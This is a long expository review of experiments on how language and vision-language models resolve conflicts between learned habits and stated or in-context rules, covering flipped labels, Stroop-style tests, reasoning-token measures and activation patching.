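*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind. It used six tasks with two labels each, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. The researchers swapped the labels on a growing share of the examples, up to all of them, and scored the models' answers against the original labels.

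Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct examples to 22.5 percent with all labels swapped. By the formula above, it reversed about 84 percent of its answers. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about 50 percent but not clearly below it, so the examples stopped them from favoring their usual answers but did not make them favor the reversed ones.

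Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a habit emerges as models get larger. OpenAI's models are weak evidence for this. The researchers classed the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models that did reverse their answers. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were trained on the same data.

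PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent when the labels were exchanged. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, followed the exchanged labels no better than chance at any size. Yet instruction tuning had improved its ability to learn a mapping from examples. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size. The failure on exchanged labels is therefore more likely due to a stronger habit than to a weaker ability to infer the mapping. Instruction tuning does not always cause this failure, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions.

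On harder tasks, models may fail because they can't learn the new labels from the examples. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With meaningless labels and eight examples of each, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than chance, even though no habit opposed the new labels. If a model can't learn that mapping, its failure to reverse the ordinary labels on the same task is weak evidence of a strong habit.

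### Symbol tuning

Instruction tuning usually pairs a clear task description with meaningful labels, so a model can often answer correctly without the examples. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and words, so the model had to use the examples to work out what each symbol meant.

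The researchers tested the models on new datasets, with four examples per label. In the flipped-label test, they swapped the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 100 percent. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below 50 percent, so they were mostly following the habit. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points in the 62-billion one and 34.0 points in the 540-billion one. None of the training prompts had swapped labels, so the models had not simply practised the test.

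Even so, the models' average after symbol tuning was not significantly better than guessing, though they did much better on a few datasets. The training stopped them from favoring the habit over the examples, but did not make them favor the examples overall. It returned them to roughly the level of the original PaLM models.

Part of the smallest model's gain may come from a weaker habit rather than better learning. Its accuracy with ordinary labels fell by 6.3 points with instructions in the prompt and by 7.3 points without them. The larger models improved slightly in both cases, so they became better at following exchanged labels without becoming less accurate with ordinary ones.

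Models can also be trained directly on the new answers. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task that asks whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Giving examples only in the prompt worked very badly, while fine-tuning worked much better.

### Two studies of small models

Two studies from late 2025 seem to contradict each other, but neither conclusion follows from the results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, while Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that all seven of their models learned flipped tasks.

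Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition. An answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the exchanged one. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that reversed every answer.

The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives results for short film reviews, in percent, scored against the ordinary labels. The last column is calculated with the formula for f.

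| Model | Eight correct examples | One exchanged | Four exchanged | Eight exchanged | Answers reversed with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 11 |

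The untuned Llama model followed the exchanged examples more often than it followed habit. Its accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight examples, and Wei and colleagues had used 32, so the study may have stopped too early to find the limit. The instruction-tuned Llama reversed fewer answers, which matches the results for PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Size does not explain the differences, since Gemma-3-4B kept to the usual labels more than both the 12-billion-parameter version and the 1-billion-parameter version, the latter of which scored 66.9 percent with eight exchanged examples.

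The prompts also contained an ordinary instruction, "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG." A model that called a positive review POS was therefore following the only rule stated in words. The examples contradicted both the habit and the instruction, so the test can't show which of the two made models keep the usual labels.

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is following the examples, either. In one task with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), the exchanged examples replaced each label with the next. With eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true label on 53.9 percent of items in one dataset and the label the examples called for on 23.8 percent. The remaining 22.3 percent matched neither, so nearly half of the model's wrong answers didn't follow the examples.

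Wang, Tse and Zhu tested seven untuned models of about one billion parameters. Three are transformers, the usual design, which can directly access every earlier token. Two are state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and two combine both designs. The researchers swapped the labels in both the examples and the test items of 16 datasets. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

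A model counted as having learned if it scored higher with examples than without them. With 16 examples, all seven models' scores rose, from between 34 and 39 to between 40 and 44 out of 100. These gains are small, and the models were still far from mastering the new mappings.

The models also had very little habit to override. Without examples, six of the seven scored higher against the exchanged labels than against the ordinary ones, and the seventh scored practically the same. A strong habit would have produced higher scores against the ordinary labels. The six models may have done better on the exchanged labels because they tended to repeat certain labels, and the exchange happened to make those labels more common among the correct answers.

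Of the seven models, Qwen2.5-1.5B seemed to rely most on habit. With 16 examples, it scored 48.6 on the ordinary task and 40.8 on the exchanged one, while the other six did better on the exchanged task. It also gained the least from the exchanged examples, at 3.1 points.

The two sets of results are compatible. Small models can learn from swapped labels, and some reverse most of their answers on an easy task, but they often learn the mapping only partly. State-space models showed the same kind of small improvement as transformers, but this is only weak evidence of whether they can overcome a strong habit.

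### Stating the exchange outright

Researchers can state the mapping explicitly to find out whether a model fails out of habit or because it hasn't inferred the mapping. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) did this with nine classification datasets in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. A *verbalizer* is the mapping from a category to the word that the model must print. Their prompts told the model, for example, to output "negative" if a film review was positive and "positive" if it was negative. The prompts contained no examples, so the model didn't have to infer the mapping from them.

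When the usual label names were swapped in this way and answers were scored by the stated rule, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50 percent. Results varied widely between datasets, which suggests the models were not simply guessing. On film reviews, ChatGPT did 1 point better than with the usual labels and GPT-4 did 5 points worse. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 96 points and GPT-4's by 99.

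GPT-4 lost 99 points on SICK, so it must have been almost perfect with the usual labels and almost always wrong with the exchanged ones. It presumably kept giving the usual label in nearly every case, since neither guessing nor an inability to judge the sentences can explain both results.

The largest model in each family did best when the rule exchanged 0 and 1, worse when it exchanged "yes" and "no", and worst when it exchanged the actual category names. All three rules are equally easy to state, so this order suggests that more meaningful labels create a stronger habit.

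Li and colleagues suspected that entailment was harder because it requires more reasoning. Asking the models to think step by step helped a lot on entailment but made ChatGPT worse on all three sentiment datasets. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, though, because on two datasets about whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, ChatGPT kept its accuracy on one and lost much of it on the other.

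The models may also have treated the instruction as unlikely to be meant literally, as Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently did with the wrongly described NAND gate. Li and colleagues tested later versions of both models with four added examples that followed the stated exchange. GPT-4's average rose from 58.4 to 88.4 percent, close to the 91.7 percent it reached with ordinary labels and examples, while ChatGPT's rose only from 52.1 to 56.4 percent. The rule already contained the whole mapping, so the examples may have helped GPT-4 by confirming that the user meant it.

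These 2023 models could reverse sentiment labels when told to, but they kept the usual entailment labels even when the rule was explicit, so failure to infer the mapping does not fully explain their errors. Flan-T5, a relative of Flan-PaLM, generally did worse than chance when told to exchange answers, which supports the view that its kind of instruction tuning strengthens habits.

GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on Wu and Xiao's test of redefined words suggests that later models are much better at applying stated reassignments. However, that test does not swap a pair of labels, and there appear to be no published results on swapped labels for the flagship models of 2026.

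### Exchanged labels in vision-language models

The same method can test VLMs, but a model that misjudges a picture will give the wrong label even if it applies the new mapping perfectly. *ChEF* (2023), a set of tests for VLMs, therefore compares each answer with the model's own earlier answer. If the model first chose A and the new rule turns A into D, then D counts as following the rule, whether or not A was correct.

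Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, used Li and colleagues' text tasks to compare language models before and after training on images. Scores generally fell after this training, including on tasks with the usual labels. But the measure penalises extra words, so a model that writes "The movie review is positive" when the required answer is "positive" gets only 0.4 out of 1.

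Adding 5,000 training examples with explicit instructions about the form of the answer raised these scores. But in the version based on Llama 3.1, the share of required words that appeared somewhere in the answer rose only from 66.9 to 67.4 percent, so most of that model's improvement came from shorter answers rather than better use of the mapping. In the version based on Llama 2, the share rose from 49.9 to 59.8 percent, so that model probably did become better at choosing the label.

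### Examples that support the stated rule

Examples can also help a model follow a rule that it was given in words but did not apply. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, a model answered "2". The question already made clear that the model should count what was in the picture, but its answer matched what it had learned about birds.

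The researchers then added other pictures, such as a dog with five legs, to the prompt along with the correct answers. They balanced the answers so that a model couldn't improve by favouring a common one. Besides counting legs, their tasks covered colour, shape, direction and spatial position. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no examples to 16.

| Qwen3-VL model | Pictures that conflict with habit | Pictures that agree with habit |
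|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| 235 billion parameters | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The examples helped more on conflicting pictures, which suggests that the models could often identify the right answer but had been answering from habit instead. If the examples had only taught the models the form of the answer, both kinds of picture should have benefited about equally.

The results for counting are less clear. The 32-billion-parameter model improved by 32.6 points on animals with an unusual number of legs but lost 7.0 points on normal ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to unreliable counting. The examples also included many unusual animals, which may have taught the model to avoid the typical number as well as to look more carefully.

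The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less, and their gains were less concentrated on conflicting pictures. On questions about which way an object faced, the 8-billion-parameter model became 11.5 points less accurate on those pictures. Shuffling the labels in the examples made little difference to the small models, so they probably made little use of the link between each picture and its answer. Their remaining errors may therefore come from a failure to learn from the examples as well as from a strong habit.

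## Testing models that have no separate response trials

Labelled examples in a prompt can change how a model answers the next item. When an experimenter puts many test items into one conversation, the model's own answers accumulate in the context and can have the same effect. Psychologists limit this kind of carry-over by dividing a session into trials.

A Stroop trial in *The Relationship Between the Mathematics Anxiety and Mathematics Achievement* begins with a cross on the screen for half a second. A coloured word follows, and the student has three seconds to press F for red or J for green. In *Shifting Instead of Drifting*, the word stays on the screen for one second, and 1.5 to 2 seconds pass before the next trial. The table compares what such trials provide with what a language model has.

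| Trial with a person | Test of a model |
|---|---|
| The stimulus appears at a known moment | The items are in the context, sometimes all at once |
| The person presses one key | The reply can have any length |
| The experimenter measures a reaction time | Each token takes a fixed number of processing steps |
| A deadline can force an early answer | The experimenter can only limit the number of tokens |
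| A pause separates one trial from the next | Earlier items and answers stay in the context unless the experimenter starts a new one |
| Practice changes the person | The weights stay the same |

Response time can't be used to measure interference in a transformer, because the model passes each token through the same stack of layers. A direct answer of "blue" takes as many steps on an incongruent item as on a congruent one. The delay a user notices depends mostly on the length of the reply and how busy the servers are.

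A model can take more steps only by processing more tokens. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) proposed adding special tokens after each word of a hard problem to give the model extra computation before it answers. Current reasoning models write out intermediate text instead, and users can often choose how much. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI offers effort settings from none to max, and raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 makes its output about 2.5 times as long. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two studies that use different settings.

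### Untimed tasks and visible histories

CogBattery, a set of 13 text tasks by Hou and colleagues, shows how much an experiment changes when it has no separate trials. They label their main adaptations with terms such as "Untimed" and "Visible". An untimed task drops the timing and the physical response of the human version. Their Stroop and flanker tasks are both untimed, and the flanker task has no deadline or reaction time. In a visible task, the material or the earlier items remain in the context.

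Both changes can make a model look better than a person for reasons unrelated to self-control or memory. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for one colour and do nothing for another. They pressed by mistake on 21.4 percent of no-go trials, while none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters made this mistake. But people had to respond within a short time limit, which encourages hasty presses, while the models had no time limit and no key to press.

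In a visible task, people learned a list of 16 words over five rounds. They recalled 7.2 words on average in the first round and gained about 1.5 words per round. The models produced 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. The models could copy the list because it was still in the context, so Hou and colleagues do not treat the result as a measure of learning.

### Substitutes for reaction time

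The log-probability margin is the simplest substitute because it gives a graded measurement for a single direct answer. Hou and colleagues provide some evidence that token probabilities track how likely an answer is to be right. They gave models two-choice general-knowledge questions and compared the probabilities of the answers the models chose. In the 41 models with enough usable data, a randomly selected correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly selected wrong one about 76 percent of the time. The confidence the models stated in words distinguished correct from wrong answers barely better than chance, at 57 percent.

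But a margin measured at the answer shows only the final difference between the two answers. It doesn't measure time, so it can't show whether the habitual answer was ahead earlier. In the experiment that changed the correct keys and controlled preparation time, people had the old answer ready before the new one. The margin is also of little use after written reasoning. Once a model has written that the ink is blue, "blue" will nearly always have a large margin, however much difficulty the model had reaching that answer.

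The number of reasoning tokens varies from item to item. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared this number with human reaction times on seven reasoning tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) summarises their finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within a task and across tasks. Five other open-weight models showed the same pattern.

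Critics objected that similar processing effort does not imply similar algorithms, and questioned whether the written steps measure effort at all. De Varda replied that the match is an empirical finding that needs explaining, even if the text does not faithfully describe the computation. For conflict tasks, it matters more whether conflict makes the reasoning longer. It did not in the letter flanker task with X, C, V and B, probably because the models used most of their tokens to find the middle letter.

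Token counts are also a coarse measure. *Think Fast* (2026) found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, uses reasoning tokens in multiples of 64. If a conflict added 20 tokens, most items would show no change and the rest would jump by 64. But the same study found that o3-mini tended to use more tokens on questions that were harder to answer without written reasoning (rank correlation about −0.7). Token counts may therefore detect large differences in difficulty but miss the small ones that a Stroop experiment measures in milliseconds.

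People can also give up on a hard problem, which shortens their reaction time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognizing that a problem is hard from spending more effort on it. A long human reaction time and a long chain of reasoning from a model needn't mean the same thing, even when the two correlate.

Limiting a model's reasoning tokens may be more useful than counting them. An experimenter could stop the same model after 0, 50, 100 or 200 reasoning tokens and make it answer. The weights, and therefore the habit, would stay the same while the available computation changed, much as in the forced-response experiments on people. Choosing a higher effort setting is not equivalent, because the model may not use the extra tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the reasoning budget did not change how closely token counts matched human effort.

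That study also suggests looking at depth within the network, since token count is "a coarse proxy" for computation. An experimenter can apply the model's final output step to the internal values after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "red" led in the early layers and "blue" in the later ones, the result would look like a habit giving way to a rule.

This substitute is appealing because the layers run in a fixed order, but it has two weaknesses. Training optimises only the final output, so an early layer may contain the right information in a form that the output step cannot use. If "blue" appears only in a late layer, that could therefore reflect a change of format. Every item also passes through all the layers, so the model never uses extra layers for a difficult one.

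A model may still give a wrong answer because of the order of steps across its layers, even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) give the example of John, who goes fishing and walks to the bank. Asked whether he can use an ATM there, a model may answer yes. They propose that such errors come from race conditions, in which the model uses information about "bank" to process a later part of the prompt before it has worked out that the word means a riverside.

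### Model size as a measure of time

Wang and colleagues propose instead using a model's number of parameters as a substitute for processing time. They plot accuracy on their picture tasks against the logarithm of model size and argue that the curve approximates how human accuracy changes with processing time. On this view, the larger models that fell below chance on the harder "squared" tasks resemble people who have had time to prepare the habitual answer but not the correct one.

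Wang and colleagues regard the fall below chance as evidence of real conflict, since a model that had merely found a shortcut should improve steadily with size. The fall shows that larger models make systematic errors, but not that size works like time.

In the equations for the squared tasks, accuracy on incongruent items falls below chance when h, the share of answers determined by habit, exceeds r, the share determined by the rule. In a person, h can rise within half a second as the habitual answer becomes ready. Across models, h can rise because larger models read text in pictures better. Similarly, a child who can't read yet won't confuse the word RED with the colour of its ink but may start to after learning to read, and that change doesn't come from having more time on each trial.

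The human experiments also vary the time at random within the same person, so the habit is equally strong at every point on the curve. The open models in Wang and colleagues' study range from 1 to 110 billion parameters, but they also differ in developer, training data, image encoder and instruction tuning. Any of these differences could change the habit, the ability to apply the rule, or both.

The last part of the human curve is missing too, since large models overcame the conflict only on the standard tasks. Joining the two sets of results into one curve combines different tasks as well as different models. The resemblance is interesting as a description of how performance changes with scale, but testing whether extra computation resolves a conflict requires varying the amount of computation in one model.

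### Long lists answered in one reply

The lack of separate trials matters most when a model answers a whole list at once. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested this case in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (*PNAS Nexus*, June 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, received pictures containing 1 to 40 words and had to name all the ink colours or read all the words. The lists were congruent, incongruent or mixed, or they consisted of office words or rows of Xs.

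Accuracy on incongruent lists fell steeply as the lists grew longer. The table combines the percentages for GPT-4o from the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, with the figure for 20-word lists from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The last column multiplies each percentage by the list's length.

| Words in the list | Correct, percent | Correct, number of words |
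|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 6.0 |

GPT-4o named about five ink colors correctly regardless of list length. It may have named the first five or so and then started reading the words, but the averages would be the same if the correct answers were scattered through the list. Only accuracy at each position could confirm that it switched.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this account less well. It was right on 76 percent of words in 20-word lists and 24 percent in 40-word lists, or about 15 and 10 words. If it had simply begun to read after a certain number of answers, it should have got at least as many right in the longer list. List length must have affected some of the earlier answers as well, perhaps because the whole picture was in the context from the start.

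Mixed lists were harder still, with accuracy on their incongruent items dropping to nearly zero, according to the news release. Dolan reports accuracy of 1 percent for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words and 10 percent for Claude at 40 words. Dolan attributes these results to incongruent lists, but they conflict with the figures above and probably come from the mixed lists.

Three different problems could produce a fall of this kind, and they predict different errors.

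| Problem | Likely wrong answer | Reading the words | Naming the ink of Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops applying the rule | The word at that position | Accurate | Accurate |
| The model loses its place | The ink at another position | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| The model links colours to the wrong positions | The ink of a nearby item | Accurate | Less accurate |

The control results favour the explanation that the models lost the rule. The abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* describes word reading as near-perfect, and Patel told Dolan that accuracy on rows of Xs was nearly perfect too. If accuracy on the Xs was also that high for the longest lists, the models could keep their place and match each colour to its position without different words to guide them. High accuracy on congruent lists adds little evidence, because a model can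 achieve it by reading the words.

The near-zero scores on mixed lists are also hard to explain by models losing their place. With four equally common colours, a model that named the ink of some other item would still be right about a quarter of the time by chance, while a model that read every word would be wrong on every incongruent item. Dolan reports that the failing models went back to reading the words. Claude's 24 percent on long incongruent lists is harder to interpret, because Claude could have occasionally named the right ink or given answers that belonged to other items.

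In an abstract from January 2025, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Supplementary Materials*) wrote that performance fell "toward chance levels", but their published abstract describes a near-total collapse. The difference matters because chance performance would suggest guessing, whereas a score well below chance suggests a habit.

Asking about one word per prompt would help show why the models stop following the rule. Dolan reports that the models did well on the study's one-word pictures, so they could apply the rule to an isolated word. Further tests could show the 40-word picture in a new conversation and ask only for the ink color of one word, such as the seventeenth. If the model answered correctly, its own earlier answers would be the likely cause of the errors in the full list. If it read the word instead, the crowded picture would be enough to cause them.

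Another option is to let the model answer the whole list but replace each wrong answer with the right one before it continues. If reading a word instead of naming its ink color early in the list leads to more reading later, this correction should stop the decline. The same effect might also explain the results on mixed lists. When RED appears in red ink, the correct answer repeats the word, so a series of such answers looks partly like reading the words aloud, and the model may continue that pattern.

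In September 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. There appear to be no published results on such lists for 2026 flagship models.

Some of these systems can also write and run a program that measures the colours. Patel told Dolan that the models tended to solve the task perfectly when they did this, but he regards it as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the word. His view is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model resists reading, but a system that names the inks correctly by running a program should pass if the aim is to find out whether it carries out a stated rule.

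The abstract concludes that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. Tests on a handful of models can't establish this about the transformer design as a whole, particularly when nobody has compared them with a different design trained on the same data. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and he expects that more training would help with longer lists. The results do show that a model's success rate on one or five words can be a very poor guide to how it does on forty.

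### Better performance after a conflict

People often do better on an incongruent item when the previous item was also incongruent. Psychologists call this *conflict adaptation*, and one explanation is that the first conflict makes people apply the rule more firmly to the next item. It is one of the few effects that can be tested only by showing a model items in sequence within the same context.

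*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment with two coloured words in each picture, either side by side or one above the other. The models had to name the two ink colours in order, and the experiment measured the log-probability of the correct second colour. For 12 of 13 models, this log-probability was higher on average when the first word was incongruent than when it was congruent. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, named every ink colour correctly in all conditions, so the task may have been too easy for that model to show the effect.

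The difference also appeared in the answers of InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model. It made Stroop errors on the second word 17.5 percent of the time after a congruent word and 2.5 percent after an incongruent one.

In experiments on people, repetition is a common alternative explanation. With only a few colours, the second item often shares a word, an ink or an answer with the first, and memory of the first can help or hinder the response to the second. The experiment on VLMs excludes this explanation, at least for specific colours, because it used six colours and the two words in a picture never shared one, whether as word or as ink.

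The possibility that the first item clarified the task is harder to rule out. If the model answers "blue" to RED in blue, its answer becomes an example of naming the ink, whereas answering "red" to RED in red could be an example of either naming the ink or reading the word. According to the study, conflict may have helped the models understand what to do, even though the instructions were explicit.

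Putting a row of blue Xs first would separate the two explanations. The answer "blue" would again show that the task is to name the ink, but without any conflict. If the Xs helped as much as an incongruent word, the benefit would come from the example. If only the incongruent word helped, conflict would be a better explanation.

The models also received both words in one picture before they gave either answer. The second word was therefore not new when they reached it, whereas it is new to a person who sees one word at a time.

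Patel, Wang and Fan's published abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, describes "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively". That phrase refers to the decline as interference builds up over a long list. It doesn't contradict these results or show that conflict adaptation was absent, because it doesn't compare incongruent items that follow a conflict with those that don't. Their mixed lists even suggest some conflict adaptation, since the models did worse on incongruent items there than in lists where every preceding item was incongruent.

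Lindsay and Jacoby found something similar in people, whose word reading interfered more when most items were congruent. Researchers use this effect deliberately. In *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention*, people did one block of Stroop trials with 75 percent incongruent items and another with 25 percent, to encourage different kinds of control. Each conflict may likewise help a model somewhat, yet the model may still stop following the rule over forty words. In a long incongruent list, every item after the first follows a conflict, and accuracy still collapses.

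### Repeating an earlier answer

A shared context can also produce errors that resemble habits but do not come from the weights. In the A-not-B error, infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place may keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. In 2024, Han and colleagues adapted this test for language models, giving them multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always A, followed by a question whose correct answer was B. Models of that period sometimes answered A, and their accuracy on some reasoning tasks fell sharply. Liu found the same kind of error in a 2026 experiment, where eight examples all labelled "cat" made small models misname a dog.

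The repeated answer comes from the prompt, so a new conversation removes it. A habit learned in training would remain. Experimenters can therefore easily distinguish the two by testing the same item in the original conversation and in a new one.

A model may also prefer a particular response label from the start. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet either one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. One of these, Gemma3 27B, always bet low even though it answered 86.7 percent of the items correctly. The researchers then labelled the two bets A and B and repeated the test with the labels swapped. Of the 51 models in this second test, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time under both labellings, so they were mostly choosing a label rather than an amount. In a Stroop task with lettered options, a preference like this could raise or lower the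 number of apparent intrusions unless the experimenter varied which letter stood for the word.

### Specifying a test for a model

A test of how a stated rule competes with a habit should put each item in a fresh context. Otherwise the result mixes the habit with the effects of earlier items and answers. To study those effects, an experimenter can use a shared context, but then has to decide whether to keep the model's own answers, including errors, or replace them with correct ones. The 40 answers to one list are also not independent. A single slip into reading can account for all the remaining errors, so the statistical analysis should compare lists.

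When items share a context, researchers should vary their order across runs and record whether each item follows a congruent, incongruent or neutral one. Each possible answer should be correct equally often, and none should be correct many times in a row. If the options have letters or positions, each letter or position should correspond to the rule's answer as often as to the habitual one.

A single answer at temperature zero shows which token was most probable on that run, and even this may not repeat exactly. When Hou and colleagues reran their models with the same software and weights, the responses matched on more than 95 percent of steps. Repeated answers at a higher temperature show how often the model follows the habit instead of the rule, but a small number of repetitions leaves that rate uncertain. A model that gives the rule's answer 20 times out of 20 could still have an error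 rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

A description of the reasoning budget has to include the effort setting, any token limit, and whether the model may run code. Recording the number of tokens used also helps, because the model may not reach a high limit. Direct and reasoned answers from the same model are best treated as two conditions, since direct answers show how strongly the habit competes when the model responds without reasoning first, and reasoned answers show whether it can apply the rule when given the chance to reason.

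Researchers should set the scoring rules before they see the results. The rules should state which colour names count as correct and how to score empty or unusable replies, which Hou and colleagues count as wrong. For lists, researchers should compare each wrong answer with the word at its own position and with the ink colours at neighbouring positions. Otherwise, a reply that skips the third colour but gets the rest right will seem wrong on almost every later word.

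## Evidence from inside the models

Suppose a user tells a model that "small" means "big" and then asks for a synonym of "small". If the model answers "big", the definition may have lowered the score of the habitual answer, "tiny", or raised the score of "big" above it without changing the score of "tiny". It may also have changed how the model represents "small" from the start, so that "tiny" never becomes a strong candidate.

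The log-probability margin can't separate these possibilities, because it is only the difference between two scores. If "tiny" has a logit of 10 and "big" a logit of 7, lowering "tiny" by 6 or raising "big" by 6 changes the margin of "big" over "tiny" from −3 to +3. To find out which part of the computation produces the answer, researchers have to alter different parts and see how the output changes.

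### Activation patching

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token in the prompt, and each layer updates the list. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations. They then run it on a second prompt and replace the activations at a chosen token and layer with the stored ones. The later layers use the replacements. If the answer changes, the difference between the two sets of activations affects the answer.

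Wang, who measured hidden interference by comparing conflict prompts with neutral ones, also patched activations from the neutral prompts into the conflict prompts. For "small" defined as "big", the neutral prompt might have "thing" in place of "small". The recovery score R is the share of the lost margin that a patch restores:

R = (M<sub>patched</sub> − M<sub>conflict</sub>) / (M<sub>neutral</sub> − M<sub>conflict</sub>)

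Here M is the margin between the rule's answer and the habitual answer. R is 0 for a patch with no effect and 1 for a patch that fully restores the neutral margin. For example, the "doctor" item has a margin of 8.03 in the conflict prompt and 16.78 in the neutral one. A patch that raised the conflict prompt's margin to 12.4 would have an R of 0.5, and one that lowered it to 5 would have an R of about −0.35.

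### Restoring the answer to a redefined word

Wang patched five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only definitions that gave a word its opposite meaning. Each model had 32 items, except Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had 14. Wang included an item only if the familiar word had caused interference in that model, since R can be calculated only when there is a lost margin to restore. The results therefore concern how to undo interference where it occurs, not how common it is.

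The patches covered up to three tokens: the defined word ("small"), its new meaning ("big") and the later "small" in the question. The token "big" is the same in both prompts, so patching it changes only what the model has added to it from the context. The table gives R at the layer where patching all three worked best. In the last column, the activation for the new meaning comes from a different item, such as the "cold" in "hot means cold".

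| Model | Layer | Both mentions of the word | All three tokens | All three, new meaning from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Patching all three tokens restored nearly the whole margin in every model. This is not very surprising in the three models where the best layer was 2 or 3. Activations that early still mostly reflect the input words, so the patch nearly replaces the conflict prompt with the neutral one. The results for the other two models, at layers 12 and 15, are more informative.

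Patching only one mention of the familiar word could make the result much worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching either mention alone gave an R of about −2.4. The model then probably represented the definition and the question as being about different words, and a definition of "thing" does not imply that "small" means big.

The patches from other items show why weakening a habit is not enough. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the logit of the habitual answer by 3.72 and raised that of the rule's answer by 0.17, so the margin grew by 3.89. A patch that took the new meaning from another item lowered the habitual answer's logit more, by 6.02, but it also lowered that of the rule's answer by 8.04, so the margin shrank by about 2. A researcher who measured only the habitual answer would have judged this unsuccessful patch the better one. The same pattern appeared in all five models, and recovery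 was lower with the other item's patch in all 142 combinations of item and model.

These patches may have failed because the copied activation usually belonged to a different word, so patching it in may have had the same effect as defining "small" as "cold". This would make both "big" and "tiny" less likely. Wang acknowledges that the experiment needs donor items with the same new meaning. Without them, it can't show whether the activation contains a link between "small" and "big" or just the identity of the word "big".

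In four of the five models, the matching patch changed the logit of the rule's answer, "big", by less than 2 but lowered that of the habitual answer, "tiny", by 3.1 to 5.6. The familiar word therefore seems to have interfered mainly by adding support for "tiny", not by removing support for "big". This is less certain than the change in the margin between the two answers, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and Wang's breakdown covers only those two answers.

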